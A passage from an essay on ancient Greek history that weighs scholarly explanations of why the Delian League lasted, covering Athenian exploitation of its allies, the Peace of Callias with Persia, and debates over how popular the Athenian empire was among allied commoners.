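The German historian H. D. Meyer, writing in 1960, called the League "from the moment of its creation an Athenian instrument of compulsion". Finley, who quotes him, agrees. He thinks Athens controlled the combined fleet almost completely at the outset, so its position in 440 differed only in degree from its position in 478.

This is too strong as a claim about ships. The allies together may have had more ships than Athens at first, so an ally with the others' support would have had a chance of resisting Athens. It is more convincing as a claim about command. Athenians led the fleet and held the money, and an ally that objected to an order had no officer of its own to appeal to.

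This is why Finley refuses to look for a year in which the League became an empire. He also rejects the idea that radical democrats such as Pericles or Cleon spoiled a decent alliance. Cimon, who commanded at Eion and Thasos, was a conservative landowner. In Finley's view, the treatment of Eion and Scyros under Cimon was as harsh as Cleon's proposal, nearly fifty years later, to kill the men of Mytilene. No ancient source names an Athenian who opposed the empire as such.

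### What Athens got out of it

The table uses Finley's list of six ways one state can exploit another to show what Athens gained and how good the evidence is.

| Form of exploitation | What Athens gained | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on allies' foreign policy | Allies that could not change sides or fight their own wars | Firm, but nobody can put a figure on it |
| Interference in politics and courts | Power to try some of the allies' criminal cases; 700 officials for the empire | The 700 comes from Aristotle, who gives the same number for officials at home, so it may be a slip |
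| Compulsory service | 25 ships from Chios and Lesbos against Samos in 440, and 30 the next year | Firm, from Thucydides |
| Tribute | Usually under 400 talents a year | Fairly firm, from inscriptions, some of them restored |
| Confiscated land | Plots or rents for perhaps 10,000 citizens in all | A modern total from scattered reports |
| Other economic control | Secure imports of grain, timber and metals; power to close harbours to others | Good evidence for the power, but little for how often Athens used it |

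In Thucydides, Pericles puts Athens' income from the allies in 431 at 600 talents, well above the recorded tribute. Finley thinks this figure also covers payments from defeated cities and the profits of the Thasian mines. Xenophon put Athens' total revenue at about that time at 1,000 talents, so the empire may have supplied three-fifths of it. The early income was much smaller. Unz (1985), in *The Surplus of the Athenian "Phoros"*, estimates the cash tribute of 478/7 at 200 to 250 talents by working backwards from later records and subtracting likely increases. This method involves several guesses, but its result is more plausible than Thucydides' figure of 460 talents.

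Much of the money went to rowers. Athens kept a standing fleet of 100 triremes, which took 20,000 men to crew in full. Nobody knows how many ships went out in a normal year, and many of the rowers were foreigners. Still, thousands of poorer Athenians must have earned wages this way every summer. Athens had a navy before and after the empire, but it could not regularly pay crews on this scale without the allies' money.

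Land was the most direct benefit. A cleruchy was a settlement of Athenians on land taken from an ally, and the settlers remained Athenian citizens. Plutarch says Pericles sent 500 settlers to Naxos and 250 to Andros. The tribute of Andros fell from 12 talents to 6 at about the time the settlers probably arrived, and that of the Chersonese, the peninsula beside the Hellespont, fell from 18 to 2. So Athens seems to have given up public income to provide farms for its citizens. Finley estimates that allotments and rents went to eight to ten per cent of the citizen body over the life of the empire.

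Rich Athenians also acquired estates in allied territory, where the law normally let only local citizens own land. We know this mainly because Athens auctioned the property of men convicted of sacrilege in 415 and recorded the sales on stone. One of them, Oionias, had land on Euboea that sold for 81⅓ talents, while the largest recorded estate in Attica was worth about 20 talents. The Euboean figure is so high that Finley suspects a mistake in the text.

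Control of the sea mattered more to Athens for supplies than for trade profits. In 426 Athens allowed Methone, a small city on the Thermaic Gulf, to import a fixed quantity of grain from Byzantium, provided that it registered with Athenian officials at the Hellespont. Athens could evidently stop other cities' grain too. But Finley finds no law that favoured Athenian merchants over foreign ones. The Athenians wanted grain and ship timber, and did not much mind who carried them.

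This evidence strongly supports the view that Athens exploited its allies, but it gives weaker support to the view that Athens had set out to do so. Nearly every figure dates from after 454, and most date from after 431. Finley concedes that his account looks static because the sources don't let him trace changes. Athens's known gains in the 470s are the captives from Eion, the land on Scyros, the plunder and the command of a large fleet.

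### Did the allies pay for the Parthenon?

The best-known charge of exploitation concerns the Parthenon, the temple of Athena that the Athenians began in the early 440s. According to Plutarch, Pericles' opponents complained that he was using money meant for the Persian war to deck out Athens like a loose woman. Pericles answered that Athens owed the allies no account of the money as long as it did the fighting. Diodorus also says that surplus tribute paid for buildings on the Acropolis.

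Adalberto Giovannini's *The Parthenon, the Treasury of Athena and the Tribute of the Allies* (1990) tested this against the building accounts, which the Athenians had cut in stone. Most of the money came from the treasurers of Athena, who looked after the goddess's own property. The Hellenotamiai, who held the tribute, contributed a few talents a year. For the Propylaea, the gateway to the Acropolis, their payments came from war booty and from the sixtieth of the tribute that Athens dedicated to Athena, which was less than seven talents a year in all. Between 433 and 423 the Athenians also borrowed more than 5,500 talents from Athena and the other gods for their wars, and recorded the interest they owed.

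Giovannini argues against the usual reply that Athena's treasure was really the League's savings under another name. If the League took in 460 talents a year and spent about 350, it saved 110 a year, or roughly 3,000 talents by 450. Even Unz, who supposes that the tribute rose over the period, gets only about 5,000. Thucydides says the reserve on the Acropolis once stood at 9,700, so at least 4,700 talents must have come from somewhere else, which was more than the buildings cost.

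He is less convincing about where the 4,700 talents did come from. He suggests land rents and, above all, the tenth of war booty that Greeks customarily gave to the gods. But his own example of a rich offering is the 100 talents that the Spartan king Agesilaus dedicated after two years of plundering in Asia. Athens would have needed 47 expeditions like that, unless it gave Athena far more than a tenth. Allied crews also served in the League fleets that won much of the booty.

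Low finds Giovannini persuasive and notes that Lisa Kallet had reached similar conclusions in 1989. The accounts seem to rule out the simple claim that the Athenians spent the tribute directly on marble. But because tribute paid for the fleet, Athens had more of its own money for other things, which Finley counts among the benefits of empire. In any case, the building started some thirty years after the League was founded, so it is weak evidence of what the founders intended.

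### Melos

The attack on Melos in 416 is the most notorious case of Athens forcing an outside city into the League. Melos was an island colony of Sparta that had never joined. Thucydides reports that the Athenians sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers, roughly half of them from allied cities. The Melians offered to stay neutral. In the debate Thucydides wrote for the two sides, the Athenians reply that their subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. After a siege, the Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 settlers.

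Persia had no part in the attack on Melos in 416. But by then Athens had fought Sparta for ten years and put down many revolts, and fear of its own subjects explains the attack without any original plan to rule. Thucydides' Athenian envoys had spoken of this fear at Sparta. Carystus is better evidence than Melos for the view that Athens sought rule from the start, because Athens had far less to fear in the 470s and still would not let a Greek city stay out of the League.

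### Reasons to think the change was gradual

Russell Meiggs (1943), in *The Growth of Athenian Imperialism*, accepts most of these facts but puts the beginning of imperialism later, in the 460s. He thinks Naxos would have looked different to people at the time, because Persia was still dangerous and the largest island of the Cyclades could do great harm in the wrong hands. The League remained popular afterwards. When Cimon sailed to the Eurymedon, the Greek cities along the coast from Caria to Pamphylia were glad to join, and only Phaselis needed a show of force. Thasos is the first case that Meiggs can explain only as aggression.

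Meiggs saw the 450s as decisive. Athens had a new, more confident democracy, and it called on its allies to fight Greeks in a war that had nothing to do with the League's purpose. Some cities drifted towards Persia. Athens responded with garrisons, resident officials, friendly democracies and, by 450, the first cleruchies on allied land. Several of the inscriptions he relies on may be later than he thought, but his point about the early years doesn't depend on them. Cities that had seen what happened to Carystus and Naxos still chose to join, which suggests they did not yet think of the League as a trap.

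The choice of Delos also counts against a plan for rule, since a city that wanted sole control would have done better to meet at home, as Sparta's league did. The usual explanation is that Athens, as the supposed mother city of the Ionians, could use the great Ionian shrine on Delos to lead them. Driscoll (2018), in *The Making and Meaning of the Athenian Empire*, finds the evidence for this thin. Delos was open to everyone, and many Greek states had staked claims there. Between 478 and 454 several allied cities, which Athens had accused of siding with Persia, probably built treasuries in the sanctuary. In Driscoll's reading, they were declaring their loyalty to the Greek cause and denying that it belonged to Athens.

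This is a reasonable inference, though Thucydides does not say who chose Delos, and the allies may have insisted on it. The treasuries are also poorly preserved, and Driscoll has to argue for their dates. Athens could intervene on Delos. The tyrant Peisistratus had cleared graves from around the temple in the sixth century, and in the 420s the Athenians dug up the rest and expelled the islanders for a year. But the later measures came half a century after the League's founding. In 478 Athens accepted, or perhaps proposed, a meeting place where other cities could make themselves seen.

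### What follows for the end of the alliance

If Athens was already ruling in the 470s, the League's survival is much less surprising. Theorists expect victorious allies to part because a common enemy held them together. On this view, the Persian threat brought the ships together and made the payments seem reasonable, but after that the Athenian fleet could hold the members whether or not the Persians came back. Athens used force against Carystus and Naxos before the victory at the Eurymedon and against Thasos after it. Finley observes that the League continued past the battle "without a moment's faltering" and kept growing, partly by compulsion, as it had before.

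Athens had no such hold in 478, however. It depended on allies who feared Persia and were willing to contribute, and most of them still had their own ships. So the Persian threat mattered a great deal while Athens was building its power, even if the end of that threat made little difference. The argument also depends on the assumption that the danger had passed at the Eurymedon, but only about twelve years later a Persian army destroyed most of the force that Athens and its allies had sent to Egypt.

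## The view that Persia remained a danger

The force that Athens and its allies lost in Egypt was fighting Persia, as the founders of the League had intended. On one view, the League lasted only because Persia remained dangerous, which gave members who had joined to fight the Persian king good reason to stay. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides writes that Athens assessed the first contributions "for the war against Persia", and that war went on, with gaps, for about thirty years. Walt expects an alliance to become fragile when its enemy weakens, so the League's survival would not contradict his theory until 449 at the earliest.

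This view is consistent with Athens having behaved badly, since a city could resent Athenian generals and still think a Persian governor would be worse.

### The war after 478

Persia lost the Aegean coast in 479, but it could still raise fleets. In the early 460s it gathered ships and an army at the river Eurymedon. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of the Eurymedon, c. 466 BCE* treats this as preparation for a third invasion of Greece, with the coastal cities as the base. That may be right, but the Persians left no account of their plans, and the king may only have wanted to stop Cimon, who was bringing one city after another into the League. Cimon attacked first and won at sea and on land on the same day. Thucydides says the Athenians captured or destroyed 200 Phoenician ships. The fourth-century historian Ephorus put the whole Persian fleet at 350 ships, and the Athenian writer Phanodemus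 at 600.

For some years the Persians stayed away. Callisthenes, another fourth-century historian, reported that Pericles, with fifty ships, and the Athenian politician Ephialtes, with only thirty, each sailed past the Chelidonian islands, off the south coast of Asia Minor, and met no Persian warships. Ephialtes died in about 461, so at least his voyage must date from the 460s. But Diodorus says that the Persians, alarmed by the growth of Athens, built triremes to replace the ones they had lost.

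In about 460 Athens and its allies had 200 ships on a campaign to Cyprus when Inaros, a Libyan king who had raised Egypt in revolt against Persia, asked for their help. They sailed up the Nile and took most of Memphis. King Artaxerxes first tried to draw them out of Egypt by sending an envoy to Sparta with money to bribe the Spartans to invade Attica. When this failed, he sent an army under Megabyzus, which drove the Greeks out of Memphis and trapped them on an island in the Nile. After eighteen months the Persians drained the channel beside it and walked across. A few survivors got home through Libya. Fifty more triremes then arrived, not knowing what had happened, and most of them were lost too.

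Thucydides seems to mean that all 200 ships of the original force were lost in Egypt, with up to 40,000 men. Many historians doubt this. Ctesias, a Greek doctor who served at the Persian court and wrote a history of Persia, gives the Athenians only forty ships there. Even by his figure the defeat was a bad one, and the Persians had again shown that they could win a large campaign.

Athens was fighting other Greeks as well as Persia in these years. An Athenian casualty list names the men of one of the city's ten tribes who died in a single year in Cyprus, Egypt, Phoenicia, Halieis, Aegina and Megara. The first three were fronts against Persia, and the last three were in Greece.

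The treasury left Delos at about the time of the defeat in Egypt. The usual date, 454/3, comes from the first of the inscribed lists that record Athena's sixtieth of the tribute, so strictly it dates the gift to the goddess rather than the move. Plutarch says the Athenians' most respectable excuse was that they had taken the money away for fear of the barbarians. In 454 the excuse was plausible. A Phoenician fleet had just helped to destroy the relief force, and Delos was a small island that could not have defended several thousand talents. (The Persians had stopped there in 490 and treated the shrine with respect, but they were not then at war with a league that banked on it.)

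Driscoll suggests a different reason, that Delos was too open to other cities' claims to suit Athenian leadership. Athens could have acted on both reasons, but it did not send the money back to Delos once the fighting with Persia had stopped, which favours Driscoll's explanation.

Cimon led the last campaign after his return from exile. In about 450 he took 200 ships to Cyprus, sent 60 of them on to Egypt, where another rebel was holding out, and besieged Citium with the rest. He died there, and the Greeks ran short of food and gave up the siege. On the way home they defeated a fleet of Phoenicians, Cypriots and Cilicians off Salamis, a city on Cyprus, and then won on land. No source records another major battle between Persia and the League for more than thirty years.

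### The Peace of Callias

Historians usually explain the lull in fighting with Persia by a treaty, the Peace of Callias, named after the Athenian who led the embassy. If Athens did make peace with the king in 449, the League lasted another forty-five years after the official end of the war that had brought it together.

Diodorus gives the fullest account of the Peace of Callias. In *Notes on the Tradition of the Peace of Callias*, Parmeggiani (2020) translates it and compares it with the other versions. According to Diodorus, Artaxerxes heard of his losses on Cyprus, consulted his friends and decided that peace was to his advantage. His commanders sent envoys to Athens, and Athens sent Callias with full powers to negotiate. Plutarch and a later compiler known as Aristodemus give somewhat different terms.

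| Writer | When the peace was made | How far Persian forces had to keep from the coast | Where Persian warships could not go | What Athens promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutarch | After the Eurymedon | A day's ride | West of the Cyanean and Chelidonian islands | Not stated |
| Diodorus | 449 | Three days' journey | Past Phaselis or the Cyanean rocks | Not to invade the king's territory |
| Aristodemus | After the Cyprus campaign | Three days' ride | Past the Cyanean rocks, the river Nessos, Phaselis or the Chelidonian islands | Not stated |

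The Cyanean rocks lie where the Bosporus meets the Black Sea, and Phaselis and the Chelidonian islands are on the south coast of Asia Minor. A Persian fleet that respected these limits could not enter the Aegean from the Black Sea or the eastern Mediterranean. Diodorus adds that the Greek cities of Asia were to be autonomous, and that the Athenians then withdrew from Cyprus.

Athenian orators of the fourth century praised the Peace of Callias and often made it sound more glorious than it can have been. Isocrates boasted that Athens had set the boundaries of the Persian king's empire. Theopompus, a historian of the same century, thought the treaty was a fake because the copy he had seen on stone in Athens was in Ionic letters, which Athens adopted for official documents only in 403/2, and not the older Attic ones. According to Plutarch, Callisthenes, the other ancient sceptic, held that the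 king had made no such agreement and had stayed away out of fear. Bosworth, in *Plutarch, Callisthenes and the Peace of Callias*, argues that Callisthenes should not be counted as a sceptic, because the Greek can mean that he "does not say" there was a treaty, not that he denies it.

Raubitschek (1964) notes in *The Treaties between Persia and Athens* that the main difficulty for modern doubters is that Thucydides never mentions the peace. His silence counts for less because his account of the period is incomplete. *Revisiting the pentekontaetia* points out that his survey also omits the end of the fighting in 449, which certainly happened, so he could have left out the treaty too.

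The historian Ernst Badian, in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Callias, Peace of*, answers Theopompus by suggesting that the original stone was destroyed in the Peloponnesian War. He suggests the Athenians had the text carved again after 386, when Persia imposed a humiliating settlement on the Greeks and the old treaty looked flattering by comparison. The new copy would naturally have been in the new letters. Parmeggiani instead thinks Theopompus and Callisthenes were attacking the orators' version, in which the king surrendered in the 460s and Athens promised nothing. They may not have disputed a treaty made in 449 that bound both sides.

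Some writers who had no reason to invent a treaty also mention things that suggest there was one. Herodotus says in passing that Callias was once on an embassy at Susa, one of the king's capitals. The orator Andocides says that his uncle Epilycus negotiated a peace with Persia, which looks like a renewal of the treaty under the next king, Darius II. Thucydides describes talks in the winter of 412/11 at which the Persian side demanded that Athens allow the king to build ships and sail along his own coast with as many as he liked. The king would hardly have needed to ask unless something had restricted him. (One manuscript has "their own coast", meaning the Athenians' coast, but the other reading is better attested and makes better sense.) The terms also suggest that the treaty was real, since a patriotic forger would probably not have had Athens give up Cyprus and leave Greek cities under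 the king.

Badian preferred an earlier date. In *The Peace of Callias* (1987) he argued that Callias negotiated the peace for Cimon shortly before Xerxes was murdered in August 465, and that the new king, Artaxerxes, confirmed it at once. Cimon's opponents drove him out of Athenian politics a few years later and went back to war with Persia. In Badian's view, Callias returned to Susa and renewed the old terms after Athens had lost in Egypt and campaigned on Cyprus. This account explains why so many ancient writers connect the peace with the Eurymedon, and why Herodotus seems to place the embassy early in Artaxerxes' reign. But it requires the king to have accepted strict limits in the 460s, and Parmeggiani doubts that he would have done so without a concession from Athens.

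If Badian is right, it is harder to argue that Persia remained a danger in the 460s. Thasos would have revolted in the same year as the peace with Persia, and the Athenians themselves would have reopened the war.

Most scholars accept that Athens and Persia made a treaty. According to Badian, the historian Klaus Meister, who himself rejected the treaty, counted 151 writers on the subject up to 1982. Of these, 114 thought it authentic, 29 did not, and the rest gave no clear opinion. More than half of the doubters wrote in the nineteenth century. Parmeggiani reports that opinion now favours 449 as the date. Whether there was a treaty matters less here than the size of the literature suggests, because the fighting stopped in about 450 either way.

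### A year without tribute

The Athenians carved the records of Athena's share of the tribute for the fifteen years from 454/3 on a single large block of marble. Editors can find only fourteen lists on it, and most editors place the missing one in 449/8. *The Athenian Tribute Lists* explains that Athens did not ask the allies for money that year because peace with Persia had removed its grounds for doing so. Other scholars suppose that the allies paid as usual, but Athens used the whole sum for some special purpose and gave Athena no share. The missing list is therefore weak evidence for a treaty.

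Either explanation of the missing tribute list for 449/8 is a problem for the view that the League lasted because of Persia. If Athens cancelled the payments that year, the Athenians saw that the peace had removed the reason for them, yet the lists resume in 448/7. If Athens collected the money without a break, it kept doing so after the peace without pausing to find a new reason. The levy was for a war and should have ended with it, but it continued for more than thirty years afterwards.

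The best reply is that keeping the peace also required a fleet, as Pericles argued when critics attacked him over the Parthenon. Plutarch says that Pericles sent out sixty triremes for eight months every year. Historians doubt the figure, but it allows a rough estimate. At a daily wage of half a drachma to one drachma per man, the crews would have cost 240 to 480 talents a year. The allies were paying less than 400. On these numbers, the tribute was about what a standing patrol of the Aegean would cost. The weakness of the reply is that nobody asked the allies whether they wanted the patrol. No source clearly records a meeting of the League's assembly after the treasury moved to Athens.

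### What the king wanted

John Hyland's *Persian Interventions* (2018) argues that the Persian kings of this period, who claimed to rule the whole world by divine favour, could see a powerful Athens as a kind of client. It rejects the older view that they wanted above all to recover Ionia and kept the Greeks weak by backing whichever side was losing. Diodorus' story of the peace fits Hyland's argument, since a Persian could have described it as the king summoning the Athenians and the Athenians obeying. The treaty also saved Artaxerxes the heavy cost of a war fleet. Hyland thinks that the king regarded the tribute of Ionia as his own to give, and let Athens have it for a generation.

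Hyland's later book, *Persia's Greek Campaigns* (2025), extends the argument back to the invasions. It argues that Xerxes marched to Greece mainly to display his power on a distant frontier, and that he had done most of what he came for when he burned Athens. In this account, the kings turned to diplomacy after the embarrassing defeats that followed. Stephen Ruzicka's *Trouble in the West*, discussed in the London Review of Books, argues that Persia's main concern in the west was always Egypt and that Greek writers exaggerated their own importance to the king. This would explain why Artaxerxes sent a large army to Memphis and no fleet to Delos.

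Rung and Sapogov (2018) do not accept Hyland's argument. In *The Aftermath of the Peace of Callias*, they think the Persians did support weaker Greeks against stronger ones, and they add that Greeks often invited Persia in for their own purposes. The simplest form of the Persian explanation requires that the king was preparing to conquer the Aegean after 449, but neither side claims this.

The satraps, the king's local governors, are better evidence that Persia remained a danger. During the 440s many towns in Caria, in the south-west of Asia Minor, disappeared from the tribute lists, and some of them may have gone back to dealing with the satrap at Sardis. That satrap helped rebels on Samos in 440. Early in the Peloponnesian War, Persian troops fought Athenians around the Ionian cities of Colophon and Notion. In the 1970s the historian Samuel Eddy called all this a cold war, in which Persian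 agents stirred up revolts to win the coast back piece by piece. Badian warned against this reading, because a town's absence from a list doesn't show why it stopped paying.

The harbour town of Kaunos in Caria shows how hard it is to tell Persian pressure from Persian opportunism. *The Revolt of Kaunos and the Assassination of Zopyros* (Hyland 2018) traces the town through the tribute lists. Kaunos paid half a talent a year throughout the 440s and 430s, while its neighbours were dropping out, and then revolted between 431 and 428. Athens sent an expedition with Zopyros, a Persian nobleman who had deserted the king. According to Ctesias, the townspeople offered to surrender to him but not to the Athenians with him. As he went in through the wall, a man named Alkides killed him with a rock. Persian forces seem to have occupied the town soon afterwards, and Zopyros' grandmother, the widow of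 Xerxes, had Alkides impaled. In 425 Athens raised the town's assessment to ten talents, probably as a punishment.

Hyland finds no sign that Persian agents started the revolt at Kaunos. The plague had weakened Athens, and the Lycians had just defeated an Athenian general further along the coast, so Kaunos had reason to doubt that Athens could protect or punish it. But Kaunos did end up with a Persian official, as the defenders of the League would have predicted.

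### What the allies could have known

No Persian army crossed to Greece after 479, but the allies couldn't have known that in 465, and a cautious city still had grounds for fear. Persia had sent a force in 490 and a far larger one ten years later, so fourteen years without an invasion proved little. The king had still been able to gather a fleet for the battle of the Eurymedon, although the League destroyed it. The murder of Xerxes and the struggle over the succession made an early attack less likely. The Thasians revolted in 465 even though they had probably thought about Persia as hard as anyone, since Herodotus says they once spent 400 talents on a single dinner for Xerxes and his army.

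In 449 most of the allies must at least have noticed that the fleet had come home from Cyprus and was not going back. A city that had heard the peace terms would also have known that the king had promised to keep his warships out of the Aegean, but it could not be sure that he would keep his word if the Athenian fleet were gone. By 431 a man of thirty had been a boy when the League last fought a major battle against Persia, and Athens was calling on its allies to fight Sparta. The satraps were still close enough to threaten cities on the Asian coast, but it is hard to see what the Persians could have done to Naxos or Euboea.

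### A danger gone or a danger held off

Persia's inactivity in the Aegean after 450 has two possible explanations. Persia may have lost interest in the region, in which case the allies were paying for protection they no longer needed. Or the Athenian fleet, funded by the allies' tribute, may have kept Persia out, in which case allies who thought the danger had passed were mistaken. Persia would have stayed away in either case while the fleet was strong, so the useful evidence comes from the two occasions when Athens suddenly lost many ships.

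After defeating the Athenian expedition in Egypt in 454, Artaxerxes recovered the country but did not go on to attack in the Aegean. Athens' losses may have been smaller than Thucydides implies, however, and within about four years it could again send out 200 ships with its allies. The Aegean was still defended, so the king's inaction does not show what he would have done if Athens and its allies had stopped defending it.

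Athens suffered a second major defeat at Syracuse in 413, and this time Persia came back almost at once. Darius II demanded that his satraps hand over the tribute from the Greek cities on the coast, which Athens had prevented them from collecting, and the satraps offered Sparta money and an alliance. In the first draft treaty, Sparta conceded to the king every territory that he or his ancestors had ever held. In 386, eighteen years after the fall of Athens, the Greeks formally accepted his successor's rule over the cities of Asia.

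The best evidence for the view that Persia remained a danger is that the king never gave up his claim to Ionia and ruled the Ionians again within a generation of their losing Athenian protection. This evidence has limits, though. Badian thinks that Athens broke the peace first by helping a Persian rebel named Amorges, so the king may have been responding to a provocation as well as seizing an opportunity. Persia also relied mostly on silver and Spartan allies to fight Athens. In 411 a satrap brought a Phoenician fleet as far as Aspendus, on the Eurymedon, but it went no further west.

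The danger was also much greater for some members than for others. The cities of Ionia, Caria and the Hellespont lay next to Persian provinces, and the Athenian fleet probably did protect them from a real threat. The Persian king made no lasting claim to Euboea or Thasos after 479, but Athens held these islands just as firmly. If protection from Persia had been the reason for keeping the League together, Athens could have let the western members leave once the fighting stopped, or at least asked them for less. But in 446, three years after the usual date of the peace, it sent an army to force the Euboeans back into the League.

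## The view that many in the allied cities gained

Athens punished some Euboeans more harshly than others after it recovered the island in 446. It drove out the Hippobotae, the rich landowners of Chalcis, and probably gave their land to Athenian settlers. It also expelled the whole population of Hestiaea, whose people had killed the crew of an Athenian ship. As far as anyone knows, it took only hostages from the other Euboeans. The British historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix inferred that the landowners had probably led the revolt.

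In *The Character of the Athenian Empire* (1954), which Low reprints, de Ste. Croix argued that a wealthy minority in the allied cities usually wanted to leave, while most of their fellow citizens preferred Athenian rule to rule by that minority. If he was right, the League lasted partly because many people in it wanted it to, and Athens needed force mainly against the rich.

### Loyal commoners and disloyal oligarchs

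Thucydides thought that the allies hated Athens. At least eight of his speakers accuse the Athenians of enslaving other Greeks or wanting to, and he says in his own voice that after the disaster in Sicily the subject cities were eager to revolt even when they lacked the strength to do so. De Ste. Croix accepted that Thucydides believed this but thought the detailed narrative proved it wrong. He wrote that "the news columns in Thucydides, so to speak, contradict the editorial Thucydides."

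In that narrative, a city in revolt is usually divided between "the few" and the demos. The few were oligarchs who wanted to keep political power for men of property. "Demos" can mean the whole people, but here it means the common people, most of them poor. De Ste. Croix found that the few nearly always started the revolt, and that the demos stayed loyal to Athens or returned to the Athenian side when it could.

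In 423 a few citizens of Mende, in the northern Aegean, betrayed the town to the Spartan general Brasidas. When an Athenian army arrived, the common people turned on the garrison of seven hundred men holding the town against Athens. The Athenians plundered Mende because it had not surrendered on terms, but they let the citizens keep their rights and deal with the traitors themselves.

The revolts of 412 look much the same. On Chios the plotters hid their plans from the people until a Spartan force was at hand. On Samos the common people rose against the landowners, killed about two hundred and exiled four hundred more. Samos then stayed with Athens to the end of the war, and the Athenians rewarded its people with citizenship.

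In Sicily in 413, the Syracusans trapped half of the retreating Athenian army and offered freedom to any islanders serving in it who would change sides. Thucydides says that the men of only a few cities accepted, although the others could expect only death or slavery. Some may have distrusted the offer, but it is hard to see why men who detested Athens would have stayed.

De Ste. Croix thought Thucydides was misled by the company he kept. Thucydides belonged to the Athenian upper class and was in exile from 424 to 404, and de Ste. Croix supposed that he spent those years mostly among men who hated the Athenian democracy. In de Ste. Croix's view, when Thucydides wrote that "the cities" longed to revolt, he was thinking of upper-class people like himself.

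Low points out that this method assumes Thucydides let slip facts that did not suit his case, so that a reader can separate the facts from the argument. But Thucydides chose what to include, and he may have included the divisions inside cities because they mattered to his story. His account of the civil war on Corcyra, for example, openly makes the general point that popular leaders everywhere called in the Athenians and oligarchs called in the Spartans. This weakens de Ste. Croix's charge of bias, though it supports his view of the revolts.

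### Diodotus and Phrynichus

Two Athenians in Thucydides seem to disagree about what the allies want. Diodotus, arguing in 427 against killing all the men of Mytilene, told the assembly that the common people in every city were friendly to Athens. He said they either refused to join the few in a revolt or, if forced to join, turned against them at once, so Athens had most of the citizens on its side when it went to war with a rebel city.

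Diodotus had an obvious reason to say so, since he wanted to save the common people of Mytilene and his opponent Cleon had called all the Mytileneans guilty. He even advised the Athenians to overlook the guilt of common people who had joined a revolt, so as not to lose Athens's only friends. This advice implies that the people sometimes did join revolts.

In 411, some Athenian officers who were planning an oligarchy at Athens hoped that it would please the allies. Their fellow officer Phrynichus, a general, replied that the cities did not want to be slaves under either an oligarchy or a democracy, and would rather be free under whichever they had. He said the allies expected no better treatment from upper-class Athenians, who had devised and proposed the measures that harmed the allies and had profited most from those measures. If those men could decide, he said, people in the cities would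 die without trial, whereas the Athenian demos was the allies' refuge and kept such men in check.

De Ste. Croix relied heavily on the second part of this speech and rejected the first. He thought an oligarch would not have admitted something so damaging to his own side unless it were true. But Phrynichus was arguing against the plan, so the admission helped him. Both parts supported his argument that an oligarchy at Athens would not win back the allies, and there is no good reason to trust one more than the other.

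In 411 an Athenian officer, Dieitrephes, abolished the democracy on Thasos as part of the Athenian oligarchs' plan. The exiled Thasian oligarchs were delighted, because he had removed the people who would have opposed their revolt, and the island soon broke away. Thucydides comments that much the same happened in other subject cities. Phrynichus was right that a friendly oligarchy would not keep them loyal, but on Thasos the democracy had been keeping the city loyal to Athens, as Diodotus would have expected. The island remained in turmoil until the Athenians recovered it in 407.

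### Whether loyalty was a free choice

Donald Bradeen replied to de Ste. Croix in *The Popularity of the Athenian Empire* (1960). He argued that the revolts in Thrace and Ionia were not fair tests of opinion, because there was always an army or fleet nearby to influence the result. He also doubted that the poor really governed the allied democracies, since few cities could afford to pay officeholders as Athens did. He thought most Greeks valued freedom above everything else. T. J. Quinn, writing in 1964, also stressed that patriotism remained strong within a divided city.

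The French scholar Jacqueline de Romilly took Bradeen's point about military pressure much further in *Thucydides and the Cities of the Athenian Empire* (1966), also in Low's collection. She compared the dates of the revolts with the course of the war. Mytilene revolted after the plague had weakened Athens, and the northern cities revolted after the Athenians lost at Delium in Boeotia and Brasidas arrived with troops. A much larger wave followed the loss of the fleet at Syracuse. Revolts increased when Athens was weaker, so a quiet city may only have been waiting for a chance. Mende is weaker evidence of loyalty on this reading, since it went over to Brasidas when he was near and back to Athens when its army came.

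She allowed one exception, for people who expected their enemies to kill or exile them and so would resist whatever the odds. Samos fits this well, because its democrats could not expect mercy if the landowners they had exiled came home. Their loyalty to Athens was real, but it began with a civil war, so it is weak evidence of what Samians had thought of the city before.

De Romilly concluded that, since behaviour proves so little, historians should believe what Thucydides tells them about opinion. This doesn't follow, because Thucydides couldn't read people's minds either, and if fear kept the allies quiet in front of Athenians, it probably kept them quiet in front of him. Her argument weakens the claim that the allies hated Athens about as much as the claim that they loved it.

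The view that allied cities cared only for their safety also fits some events badly. In 405 the Spartan admiral Lysander had a powerful fleet off Asia Minor, and such a city would have surrendered. Iasus, Cedreae and Lampsacus resisted, and he stormed them all. According to Diodorus, he killed the eight hundred male citizens of Iasus and sold the women and children. Iasus may have had an Athenian garrison, which would explain some of the resistance, but garrisons do not explain all such cases. Ephesus, by contrast, had no visible pro-Athenian party in these years, as de Ste. Croix acknowledged.

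### What ordinary citizens could gain

De Ste. Croix thought protection from their own oligarchs was enough to explain why poorer citizens favoured Athens. Athens supported many democracies, sometimes with a garrison, as at Erythrae. It also moved serious criminal cases from allied courts to its own. The Old Oligarch, who disliked the whole arrangement, says that Athenian juries protected the common people of the cities and ruined their opponents. He adds that if the allies tried these cases at home, they would get rid of Athens' friends.

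The empire's defenders also claim that it brought safety from Persia, less piracy and more trade. Safety from Persia mattered mainly to the cities of Asia Minor. The evidence that piracy declined is thin. Cimon's capture of Scyros is the best-known case, and nobody recorded how many ships pirates took before and after it. A strong fleet in the Aegean must have made piracy harder, but Athens also used the fleet to decide where other cities' grain could go.

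Trade is no easier to measure. In 1999 the archaeologist Robin Osborne found that archaeologists had excavated too few cemeteries in the allied cities to compare how much Athenian pottery reached cities inside and outside the empire. Scholars had recorded works by or close in style to one Athenian vase painter, the Phiale Painter, at sites from Sicily to the Near East. Only five came from within the empire, four of them from Delos and the neighbouring islet of Rheneia. This distribution almost certainly reflects where people have dug.

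Pay for rowers would have reached poorer men directly. In Thucydides, the Corinthians talk of luring away the foreigners in Athens' fleet with higher wages. At half a drachma to a drachma a day, a man could earn 75 to 150 drachmas in a five-month season. De Ste. Croix guessed that pay might also explain why so many allies gave up sending ships. If the first assessments made no allowance for paying the crews, the poorer men who had to row were right to refuse. The refusals that Thucydides attributed to laziness may have been disputes over wages. Once a city sent silver instead of ships, the rich could bear the cost at home, and a poor man could row for Athens if he wanted the money.

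### How heavy was the tribute?

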